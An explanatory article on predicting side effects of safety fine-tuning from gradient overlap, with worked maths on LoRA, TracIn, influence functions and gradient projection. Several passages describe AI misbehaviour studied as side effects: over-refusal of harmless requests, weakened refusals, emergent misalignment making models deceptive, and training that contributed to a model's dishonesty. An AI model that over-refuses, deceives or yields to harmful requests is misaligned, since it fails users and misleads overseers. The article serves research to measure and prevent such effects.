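# Predicting the side effects of narrow safety fine-tuning from gradient overlap between tasks

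## What narrow fine-tuning is and what it can change by accident

Narrow fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on data that cover one task or one kind of behaviour. Developers often use it for safety, for example by training a model on good refusals until it reliably refuses dangerous requests. This training can also have side effects, which are changes, good or bad, in behaviour that doesn't appear in the examples. A model trained to refuse questions about explosives may start refusing questions about firework displays, or get worse at arithmetic.

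Developers mostly discover side effects by training a model and then testing it. Predicting them before training would take less compute. Developers could compare the direction in which the new data would push the model's weights with the direction that would strengthen some other behaviour. If the two directions are roughly the same, the training should strengthen that behaviour too. This comparison is called gradient overlap, and experiments are needed to test whether it predicts what happens in a real training run.

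### How fine-tuning works

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computation depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining on a vast body of text first sets these weights, and later rounds of training adjust them. The starting checkpoint for a round of fine-tuning is the model just before that round begins.

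In supervised fine-tuning the data are pairs, each with a prompt x and the answer y that the developer wants. The model's probability for the whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the single tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets it out, is the negative logarithm of that product:

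L = −log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is lower when the answer is more likely. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, their product is 0.08 and the loss is 2.53. If training raises the middle probability to 0.6, the product rises to 0.24 and the loss falls to 1.43.

Each weight has a slope: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. A training step moves every weight a little way against its slope:

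θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A step normally uses a small batch of examples, and a run has many steps. For example, *PLoRA* (2025), a system for running many fine-tuning jobs at once, searches learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.0004 and batches of 1 to 32 examples. Adam and other common optimisers rescale the slope for each weight before each step, so the weights do not move exactly along the raw gradient.

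In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the gradients of the two methods in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. Both contain the term ∇ log p(y | x), but supervised training takes y from the dataset, while reinforcement learning takes y from the model's current output and multiplies the term by the reward. This difference matters for forecasting because a supervised dataset exists before training, so anyone with the starting checkpoint can compute its gradient, whereas the answers used in step 500 of reinforcement learning are generated only after the model has taken 499 steps.

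Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), now the standard method for large models according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), trains far fewer weights. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant and only A and B are trained. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the shorter dimension of A and B) is 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

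LoRA matches full fine-tuning in some comparisons and falls slightly behind in others. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, with a learning rate about ten times higher. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a stricter comparison in which LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. For a gradient forecast, this gap matters less than which weights can change. B normally starts at zero, so the gradients for A are zero at the first step and only B changes. A gradient taken over the original weights therefore describes a different training run from the LoRA run.

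### What safety training aims at

Teaching refusal is the most familiar goal. Honesty is another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes training the model to answer when it is confident, to decline when it is not, and to avoid inventing facts or sources. A third goal is to remove dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as removing a target's influence while preserving other capabilities. The crudest method reverses the sign of the training step, so that hazardous answers become less likely. The usual test is WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, according to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

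A dataset for refusal training might begin with these four invented pairs:

| Prompt | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|
| Which cleaning products make a poison gas? | I can't help with making a poison gas. |
| How do I get into my ex-partner's email account? | I can't help with breaking into someone's account. |
| Write a note that will scare my neighbour into moving. | I can't help with threatening anyone. |
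| What is the best time of day to rob a small shop? | I can't help with planning a robbery. |

Because no row contains a harmless request, the pairs fit more than one rule. They fit the rule the developer intended, which is to refuse help with harming people. They fit equally well with other rules, such as refusing anything about cleaning products or email accounts, or beginning every answer with "I can't help". Learning any of these rules lowers the training loss. The model also uses the same weights to answer every other prompt, so a training step that makes these four refusals more likely will usually change the probability of a refusal elsewhere, for example when someone asks which cleaning products they should never mix.

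Developers often mix ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data to limit accidental changes. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, trained on 500 safety examples mixed with 500 ordinary helpful ones. The ordinary examples train the model to keep ordinary answers likely, but they protect only the behaviour they cover.

### Four kinds of side effect

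Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench as tests for it; both consist of harmless prompts that sound risky.

Lost skills are abilities that fine-tuning weakens. In one run that *TMS* (2026) reports, 500 steps of supervised training raised a model's score on a mathematics test from 48.1% to 52.5% but lowered its score on the ARC-C benchmark from 66.9% to 59.1%. Unlearning hazardous knowledge can also damage harmless expertise in closely related topics, as *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

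Weakened refusals are the opposite of over-refusal. The model begins to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, sometimes after training on only harmless data. Researchers usually measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with.

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow flaw, such as writing insecure code, can make it harmful or deceptive across many unrelated subjects. This broad change in behavior is called emergent misalignment.

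These can occur together, and a developer who measures only one can wrongly judge a run successful. When *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight model on adversarial requests, the attack success rate on one test fell from 11.5% to about 2 or 3%, but refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to more than 32%.

Side effects can also be beneficial. Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on refusals in a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, and the models became safer in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the data. Gradient overlap can suggest that a behaviour will become more or less common, but people have to judge whether that change is desirable.

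To forecast any of these changes from gradients, a researcher must first turn the behaviour into a loss by choosing a probe set, a small set of prompts and answers that represents the behaviour. A probe set for over-refusal could pair harmless questions with refusals. Some designs use two answers per prompt. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) give each test prompt one answer that clearly shows a behaviour and one that does not, and compute how much more likely the model is to give the first. Comparing the two helps because training may make all short or all polite answers more likely, and a change that affects both answers largely cancels out.

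A probe set has two weaknesses. It is only a proxy for behaviour, because a refusal can become more likely without becoming likely enough for the model to produce it. Someone also has to write the probe set, so the method cannot forecast side effects that nobody thought of.

### Three things that go by the name of prediction

A forecast, strictly speaking, uses only the starting checkpoint and the training data. A warning comes during training, when an early test shows a behaviour beginning to change. An explanation comes after training, when a researcher knows that the side effect happened and looks for its cause in the finished model. Papers use "predict" for all three. For example, *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) uses "pre-hoc" for both information available before training and signals from early training steps, though its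 mathematics keeps the two separate.

Only a forecast can save the whole training run, since a developer with ten candidate datasets and a reliable forecast can discard nine and train once. A warning during training can save the rest of the run, and Anthropic gets such warnings by testing snapshots of its models throughout post-training. An explanation comes too late for the run it explains, but it may improve the next one. Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resistance to adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty, and left that training out of Opus 4.8. The change also made Opus 4.8 worse at running a simulated vending-machine business. It finished with $2,992 at maximum effort, against $10,937 for its predecessor, partly because scammers fooled it more easily.

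Computing the gradient of a whole dataset for a forecast takes about as much computation as one training pass over it, so much of the saving depends on using a sample of the data, or on avoiding repeated passes and testing each finished model.

A gradient measured at the starting checkpoint is a forecast only if the researcher chooses the probe set and the layer to examine before seeing which datasets caused trouble. Otherwise, it is an explanation of known results. The forecast also needs checking against real training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes such a check. The researchers took a reading at the starting weights, then fine-tuned on each dataset with three random seeds and measured the actual change at six points along the way. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026)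 instead describes a useful audit, done after the expense of an intervention, that tests statistically which differences in behaviour are real.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose a developer has five candidate datasets and worries about over-refusal. Before training, the developer computes the gradient overlap between each dataset and a probe set of refusals to harmless questions. Positive overlap means that a small training step on the dataset should make those refusals more likely. The developer then trains a separate model on each dataset and measures how many percentage points its refusal rate on harmless requests has risen. The numbers here are invented.

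| Dataset | Gradient overlap (forecast) | Share of answers that are refusals | Measured rise in over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests | 0.31 | 100% | 24 |
| Crime requests mixed with ordinary ones | 0.22 | 60% | 31 |
| Corrections of false claims | 0.15 | 5% | 3 |
| Medical questions, some declined | 0.04 | 20% | 12 |
| Arithmetic | −0.02 | 0% | 1 |

Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. With no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of datasets and d is the difference between a dataset's two ranks. The forecast ranked weapons above crime and corrections above medical questions, but both pairs came out in the opposite order. Four datasets are therefore off by one rank each, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 0.8.

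AUC (area under the curve) suits a yes-or-no outcome. If a rise of ten points or more counts as harmful, three of the datasets are harmful and two are not, giving six pairs of one harmful and one harmless dataset. AUC is the share of those pairs in which the harmful dataset has the higher score. The forecast orders five pairs correctly and gets the pair of medical questions and corrections wrong, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would average 0.5.

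Both numbers are still weak evidence, even though they look respectable. With only five datasets, a random ordering reaches a rank correlation of 0.8 or better one time in fifteen. Neither measure reflects the size of the change, so a forecast can order the datasets perfectly and still leave the developer unsure whether to expect a rise of two points or thirty. Repeated runs on the same data also differ, partly because the data is shuffled randomly, so some of the apparent forecast error may come from this variation.

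The comparison with the third column is more damaging. Counting the refusals in each dataset takes seconds and needs no gradients, yet it gives a rank correlation of 0.9 and an AUC of 1, so the gradient computation was unnecessary in this example.

Good tests therefore include a simple baseline. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) includes one called drift, which forecasts the change in a behaviour as its average change across the model's other training runs, whatever their purpose. A developer who has already fine-tuned the same model for another purpose can use the results of that run as a stronger baseline. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to forecast which problems a new reinforcement-learning run would improve. On one base model, the gains of a single checkpoint from a different run correlated with the new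 gains at 0.37, compared with 0.28 for the best signal computable from the base model alone.

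## How one task's gradient predicts the change in another

Forecasting a side effect involves two sets of examples, the fine-tuning data (task A) and the probe set (task B). The model trains only on A, and the goal is to predict how much B's loss changes when a training step reduces A's loss.

### One training step

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the model's current weights θ. A step on A changes the weights by −η g_A. For a small step, the change in B's loss is each weight's slope in g_B times its movement, added up over all the weights:

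L_B(θ − η g_A) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The term g_A · g_B is the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. The forecast is first-order, meaning that it treats the slopes as constant during the step. Curvature changes them slightly, but the resulting error shrinks with the square of η, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter.

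Suppose a model has only two weights, A's gradient is (2, 1), B's gradient is (1, −3), and η is 0.1. A training step on A changes the weights by −0.2 and −0.1. The first change lowers B's loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.3, so B's loss rises by 0.1. The formula gives the same result, since the inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1, and −0.1 × −1 = 0.1. A's own loss falls by about 0.1 × (2² + 1²) = 0.5, so a developer who watches only the training loss won't see that B got worse. The inner product is the same in either order, so a step on B with the same η would also raise A's loss by 0.1.

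Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, tested the formula on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each training step with the actual change, and the correlation was 0.978. This is good evidence that the formula works for single steps, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast a whole run, because they computed each prediction from the weights at the start of that step.

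### Which sign is bad

Positive overlap makes the probe answers more likely, so whether it is desirable depends on which answers the developer put in the probe set.

| Probe answers | Positive overlap | Negative overlap (conflict) |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, such as refusals of harmless questions | Bad sign | Good sign |
| Wanted, such as correct sums | Good sign | Bad sign |

If the probe set has an unwanted and a wanted answer for each prompt, the developer can subtract one overlap from the other. Suppose the training data have an overlap of 0.3 with refusing a harmless question and 0.5 with answering it. Both answers become more likely, but the helpful one gains more, so the developer should forecast slightly less over-refusal. A developer who measured only the refusals would have forecast more over-refusal.

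Published scores differ in their sign conventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, uses the convention above, in which a positive inner product means that the test loss falls. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) keeps the minus sign in its influence score, so a negative score means that an example is helpful. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses (1 − cosine)/2, which is 0 when two gradients point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions.

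### Four ways to compare two gradients

The inner product is one of several measures in use. The table below shows four of them for the two-weight example, with each weight treated as a separate layer.

| Measure | Value in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | −1 | Whether its size comes from direction or from length |
| Cosine | −0.14 | The length of both gradients |
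| Share of layers in conflict | 1 of 2 | The strength of each conflict |
| Norm ratio | 0.94 | Direction |

The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths (norms), here −1/(√5 × √10) ≈ −0.14. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In large models even serious conflicts have small cosines. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning data with the gradient of a safety objective. The cosine was 0.02 when the user's data were harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of them were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. Even in the last case, the angle between the gradients was about 99 degrees, only slightly more than a right angle.

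Researchers often prefer the cosine because a few long gradients can dominate a ranking by inner product. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that the influence of some unusual training examples is overestimated because their gradients are very large. Answer length can also distort the ranking. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over the tokens of each answer in *LESS*, their method for choosing training data, and found that short answers had longer gradients. Ranking by inner product therefore favoured short answers, and the models trained on them did markedly worse, so the researchers switched to the cosine.

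The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, which helps predict how much the loss will change. If B's gradient were (0.01, −0.03), the cosine would still be −0.14, but the step would raise B's loss by only 0.001. The cosine also becomes erratic when one gradient is close to zero. Partly for this reason, *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) found that cosines varied most for pairs of tasks of intermediate similarity. The paper treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic of conflict, not a full theory of forgetting. This instability is a problem for safety work because when a model already gives the probe answers almost every time, their gradient is tiny and its direction is mostly noise.

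Cai and colleagues make up for the missing length with a second measurement. They compute the conflict separately for each attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens. They then switch off each head and record how much the model's accuracy and refusals change. To get the final score, they multiply the conflict by a factor that is high for heads that matter more to accuracy than to refusal. Even when a head's gradients conflict strongly, changing it does little harm if the head is redundant.

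*Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) computes the cosine between each pair of tasks' gradients in every layer, then counts how many pairs in that layer fall below a chosen threshold. The counts show which layers have conflicts, but with a threshold of zero they treat a slight conflict the same as a total one. For example, if two tasks' gradients have an inner product of −0.1 in each of nine layers and +2 in a tenth, 90% of the layers are in conflict, yet the total is +1.1, which predicts that B's loss will fall.

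*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) makes the same kind of count for single weights. Between 50% and 75% of the weights had conflicting slopes, and their contributions generally outweighed the rest, so the overall overlap was negative, in agreement with the count. Pooling can also hide a pattern. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) compared a geometric measure of interference between image tasks with the forgetting that followed. The correlation was positive in six of the seven layers, but the pooled correlation was negative, contrary to the theory. Differences in task difficulty had distorted the pooled figure.

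The norm ratio compares only the lengths of the two gradients. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as 2‖g_A‖‖g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²), which is 1 when the lengths are equal and approaches 0 as they become more unequal. It matters most when a model trains on both tasks at once, because the longer gradient dominates the combined step. In narrow fine-tuning, B contributes nothing to the step unless the developer mixes in examples of it, so the norm ratio adds little to a forecast of how B will change.

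The inner product is the right quantity for predicting the size of a change because it appears in the formula. The cosine is usually safer for ranking examples of very different lengths, and reporting both quantities takes no extra work.

### From one step to a whole run

The simplest way to forecast the change over a whole run is to measure the overlap at the starting checkpoint and multiply the one-step change by the number of steps. This assumes that the overlap stays constant during the run.

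TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, measures it repeatedly instead. The total fall in a test example's loss over a run is the sum of the falls at each step, and TracIn credits each of these to the training example used in that step. Recording every step would be too expensive, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

Here z is a training example, z′ is a test example, θᵢ is the model at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate around that checkpoint. Suppose the overlap is 4 at the first checkpoint, 1 at the second and −2 at the third, with a learning rate of 0.1 throughout. TracIn then estimates that the loss on z′ falls by 0.3. Using the first checkpoint's overlap for all three would have given 1.2.

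TracIn's scores depend on which checkpoints are used. Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some training photographs and used TracIn to find them. They found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. On handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss has levelled off.

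TracIn uses checkpoints from a training run, so it can explain the run only after it has happened. However, Garima and colleagues point out that the formula also works for an example that was never in the training data: it estimates the effect the example would have had at each checkpoint. A developer can therefore score a new dataset on checkpoints from an earlier run, but the score is a useful forecast only if the weights would pass through similar values in the new run.

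Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to modern machine learning, answer a different question. If training gave one example slightly more weight and then continued until the loss could fall no further, how would the loss on a test example change? Their answer is

influence(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H, the Hessian, is a matrix that records the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the gradient in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other training examples resist movement there, and enlarges it in flat directions. This can reverse a forecast. In the two-weight example, let the curvature be 1 for the first weight and 10 for the second. The weighted overlap is 2 × 1/1 + 1 × (−3)/10 = 1.7, whereas the plain overlap was −1. A single step on A hurts B, but giving A more weight in training that runs to the end helps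 B.

Koh and Liang show that the curvature matters in practice too. When they left the inverse curvature out of the formula for a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of the same digit as the test image looked helpful, although many were harmful. In a classifier for all ten digits, the formula with the inverse curvature included predicted changes that closely matched the actual changes after removing single examples and retraining.

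The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is true for a fine-tuned language model. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the usual workaround: use the final weights anyway, with an approximate curvature matrix, and sometimes average the scores over several training runs. Like TracIn's checkpoints, the final weights are not available before training.

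TracIn's formula can also mispredict because it assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models are trained with Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's slope by a running measure of the slope's size. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same distance, in a direction set by the sign of its slope. Suppose A's gradient is (4, 1) and B's is still (1, −3). The plain overlap is 4 − 3 = 1, so B's loss should fall. Adam's first step instead follows (1, 1), whose overlap with B's gradient is 1 − 3 = −2, so B's loss rises.

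LESS corrects for this by replacing the training example's gradient with the update that Adam would make, written Γ:

score(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(z′, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))

Γ depends on Adam's running averages, which come from earlier training steps and so depend on the data the method is meant to choose. Xia and colleagues avoided this circularity with a short warm-up run of four passes over a random 5% of the data, and they got worse results without it. Training on the 5% of examples with the highest scores often beat training on the full set of about 270,000. LESS is not quite a strict forecast, because it needs more than the starting checkpoint, but the warm-up takes much less compute than training on everything.

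### Why training on one prompt changes another

The overlap is a single number, and we can't tell from it alone why it is large or small. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits the effect of a training step into three factors that are easier to interpret.

Just before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Let J(x) be the table of slopes of all the logits for prompt x with respect to all the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is J(x)ᵀG(x), where G is the list of the model's probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. For training prompt x and probe prompt x′, the overlap is then

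g_A · g_B = G(x′)ᵀ K(x′, x) G(x), with K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ

K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly a change to the logits on one prompt carries over to the logits on another, as the model stands at that moment. Ren and Sutherland use it to predict the change in every token's log-probability on the probe prompt:

Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η 𝒜(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

G is the push from the training example, K carries that push to the other prompt, and 𝒜 subtracts an average so the probabilities still add up to 1.

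An invented example shows how the three combine. Suppose answers can begin with only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". On a harmful training prompt, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6, and the target is "Sorry", so G is (−0.4, 0.4). On a harmless probe prompt, it gives "Sorry" 0.1 and "Sure" 0.9. Let K pass on half of each token's change, and let η be 0.1. The probe logits then change by 0.02 for "Sorry" and −0.02 for "Sure". The average change, weighted by the model's probabilities on the probe prompt, is −0.016. Subtracting it from each logit change gives changes in log-probability of 0.036 and −0.004. The chance of refusing the harmless request therefore rises from 10% to about 10.4% in one step.

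The decomposition separates two reasons why a dataset might have no side effects. K may be small because the model handles the two prompts differently, or G may be small because the model already gives the training answer. If "Sorry" had started at a probability of 0.99, the push would have been 40 times weaker. Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the role of K with handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 makes the network more likely to read a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but has little effect on digits that look different.

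Full answers are harder to handle than single labels because every token in the training answer affects every token in the probe answer, and K depends on the answers as well as the prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to over-refusal, simplifies the problem by looking only at the first token. This is reasonable because refusals often begin with a stock phrase, but it would miss cases where a model starts helpfully and then declines.

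Changing the training method mainly changes G. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland found that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer can also lower that of other answers and concentrate probability on the most likely one, which they call the squeezing effect. For example, if three possible answers have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and one large step (η = 1, applied directly to the logits) pushes down the last, the new probabilities are about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The middle answer loses about 40% of its probability although the step did not target it. The first-order formula correctly predicts that the middle answer's log-probability falls, though it gives a fall of 0.47 and the actual fall is 0.53. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*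 (2025) extends this analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) explains that the kernel K hardly changes in very wide networks trained with small learning rates, so a kernel measured at the start would describe every later step. For language models, the paper reports that Ren and Sutherland confirmed only that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. That finding supports ranking datasets more than it supports predicting how large each side effect will be.

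### How large a cosine chance can produce

A cosine of −0.14 means little in a model with two weights, where the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of about 0.7. This typical size shrinks as the number of weights, n, grows. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector once that vector is scaled to length 1. The squares of its n coordinates then add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n.

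*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared gradients from a single layer with more than 26 million weights. Random vectors with that many entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. A cosine of 0.02 is a hundred times larger, so by that standard it looks like overwhelming evidence of a link.

Gradients from unrelated examples can overlap because real gradients are far from random. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is a sum over tokens, and each term multiplies the layer's input by the gradient passed back from the output. Two texts with similar wording or formatting share some of those inputs, whatever their subject. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, cites evidence that most of the variation between gradients lies in a small number of directions. If gradients effectively varied in only 100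 directions, unrelated examples would typically have cosines of about 0.1.

Measured baselines for gradient overlap differ a great deal between models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted examples of a special task into ordinary training text and compared the task's gradient with the gradient from the rest of the text, on the neurons most important to the task. The average cosine was 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights and almost exactly zero in a model with a billion. The paper attributes the overlap in the smaller model mostly to random collisions. In the larger model, individual values still varied by about 0.02.

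The 1/√n rule is therefore a poor test of significance. A better test is to compute the probe set's overlap with several datasets that should be unrelated to it, in the same model and layers, and check whether the candidate dataset's overlap stands out from theirs. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* uses a related correction, subtracting the average similarity so that what all the examples share does not hide their differences.

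### Measuring overlap in a large model

Overlap is simple to define, but the gradients take up a lot of storage. One gradient from a model with 600 million weights takes up 2.4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so storing one for each of a million examples would take 2.4 million gigabytes. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, October 2026) describes SimpleLoRIF, which reduces the storage needed by compressing the gradients and using only part of the model.

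The method begins by computing a separate gradient for each example. The prompt and answer pass through the model in a forward pass, and a backward pass then computes the slopes from the output back towards the input. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a whole batch, which takes less compute but hides each example's contribution. An average is enough for comparing whole datasets, because the overlap with an average gradient equals the average of the overlaps. Separate gradients are needed to find which examples are responsible, and also to compute cosines, since each example's gradient has its own length.

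The next stage is random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a short list of random combinations of them. Inner products between the short lists are correct on average, and their error falls as the lists get longer. LESS keeps 8,192 numbers per example, so its cosines have a typical random error of about 0.01, which is too large to detect a true cosine of 0.002. SimpleLoRIF uses a more efficient form of projection, introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024). It compresses the signals entering a layer to 32 numbers and the slopes coming back to another 32, then multiplies them together. This produces a 32-by-32 table for each linear layer without building the full gradient.

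Low-rank storage reduces the table's 1,024 numbers to 64 by approximating the table as the product of one column, u, and one row, v, each with 32 numbers. The overlap between two examples is then the sum over layers of (u · u′)(v · v′), which can be computed without rebuilding the tables. This approximation, which comes from LoRIF, keeps only the strongest pattern in each table, but Li and colleagues found that the scores remained useful, and that using extra storage for a larger projection helped more than using it to keep extra patterns. On one dataset of 233,000 examples, LoRIF's compression and a less demanding treatment of curvature together cut the time to answer 1,000 queries from 211 seconds to 7.

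Finally, SimpleLoRIF saves computation by using only the model's last four blocks. A transformer, the usual design for language models, is a stack of similar blocks, and the backward pass starts at the last one, so it can stop early. With the 600-million-weight model Qwen 3 0.6B, Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 257 examples per second. However, SimpleLoRIF cannot detect an overlap that exists only in the earlier blocks.

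Reddy and colleagues chose these settings using a mathematics test. They scored each test question by its highest cosine similarity with any training example, then checked whether the score identified the questions that a model answered correctly only after training. Using four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, compared with 0.65 for two blocks, and using six or eight added little. The four-block result is better than chance but far from reliable, and it may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the number of blocks using the same test. The task was also easier than predicting most side effects, because the training data and the test were both mathematics.

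SimpleLoRIF leaves out LoRIF's curvature correction. Reddy and colleagues argue that they only need to rank examples, not predict the change in loss accurately. But curvature can also change the ranking, as it did in Koh and Liang's test with 1s and 7s, so their argument is incomplete and the omission has to be justified by results. Filtering Tulu 3 with SimpleLoRIF scores made models from three families harder to trick into harmful answers, but when the researchers applied the method to insecure code, the scores did not always transfer from one model to another.

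## What multi-task learning found about conflicting gradients

Most of the evidence about gradient conflict comes from multi-task learning, in which one network trains on several tasks at once. The tasks share most of the network's weights, and each usually has its own small output layer. Sharing weights can improve performance. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites an early experiment in which a network got better at recognising doors when it also learned to recognise doorknobs. But a shared network sometimes does worse on a task than a network trained on that task alone, an effect called negative transfer.

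Gradient conflict is a natural explanation for negative transfer. Each step of joint training follows the sum of the tasks' gradients, so two gradients with a negative inner product partly cancel each other. If this explanation is right, gradient overlap should predict which tasks harm each other, and removing the conflict should prevent the harm.

### Removing the conflict

PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the gradients before each step. If the gradients of A and B conflict, it removes from A's gradient the part that points against B's:

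g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B, if g_A · g_B < 0

It corrects B's gradient in the same way and then adds the two gradients. It leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged. SafeGrad, a later method, uses this projection to protect a language model's safety training.

In the earlier two-weight example, A's gradient is (2, 1), B's is (1, −3), and their inner product is −1. The corrected gradient for A is (2, 1) + 0.1 × (1, −3) = (2.1, 0.7). Its inner product with B's gradient is zero, so a small step along it leaves B's loss almost unchanged. The corrected gradient for B is (1.4, −2.8), and the combined step follows their sum, (3.5, −2.1).

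The plain sum, (3, −2), would have worked too. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers A's loss by about 0.4 and B's by about 0.9, even though the gradients conflict. PCGrad lowers them by 0.49 and 0.98, partly because its step is 13% longer. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict alone does no harm, but argue that it does when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves steeply.

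If A's gradient is ten times longer, (20, 10), and the learning rate is cut to 0.01, the plain sum becomes (21, 7), which lowers A's loss by 4.9 and leaves B's unchanged. PCGrad's step lowers A's loss by the same 4.9 and B's by about 0.1. With steep upward curvature, the plain sum does worse than these figures, because the first-order formula overestimates the drop in A's loss and underestimates the rise in B's.

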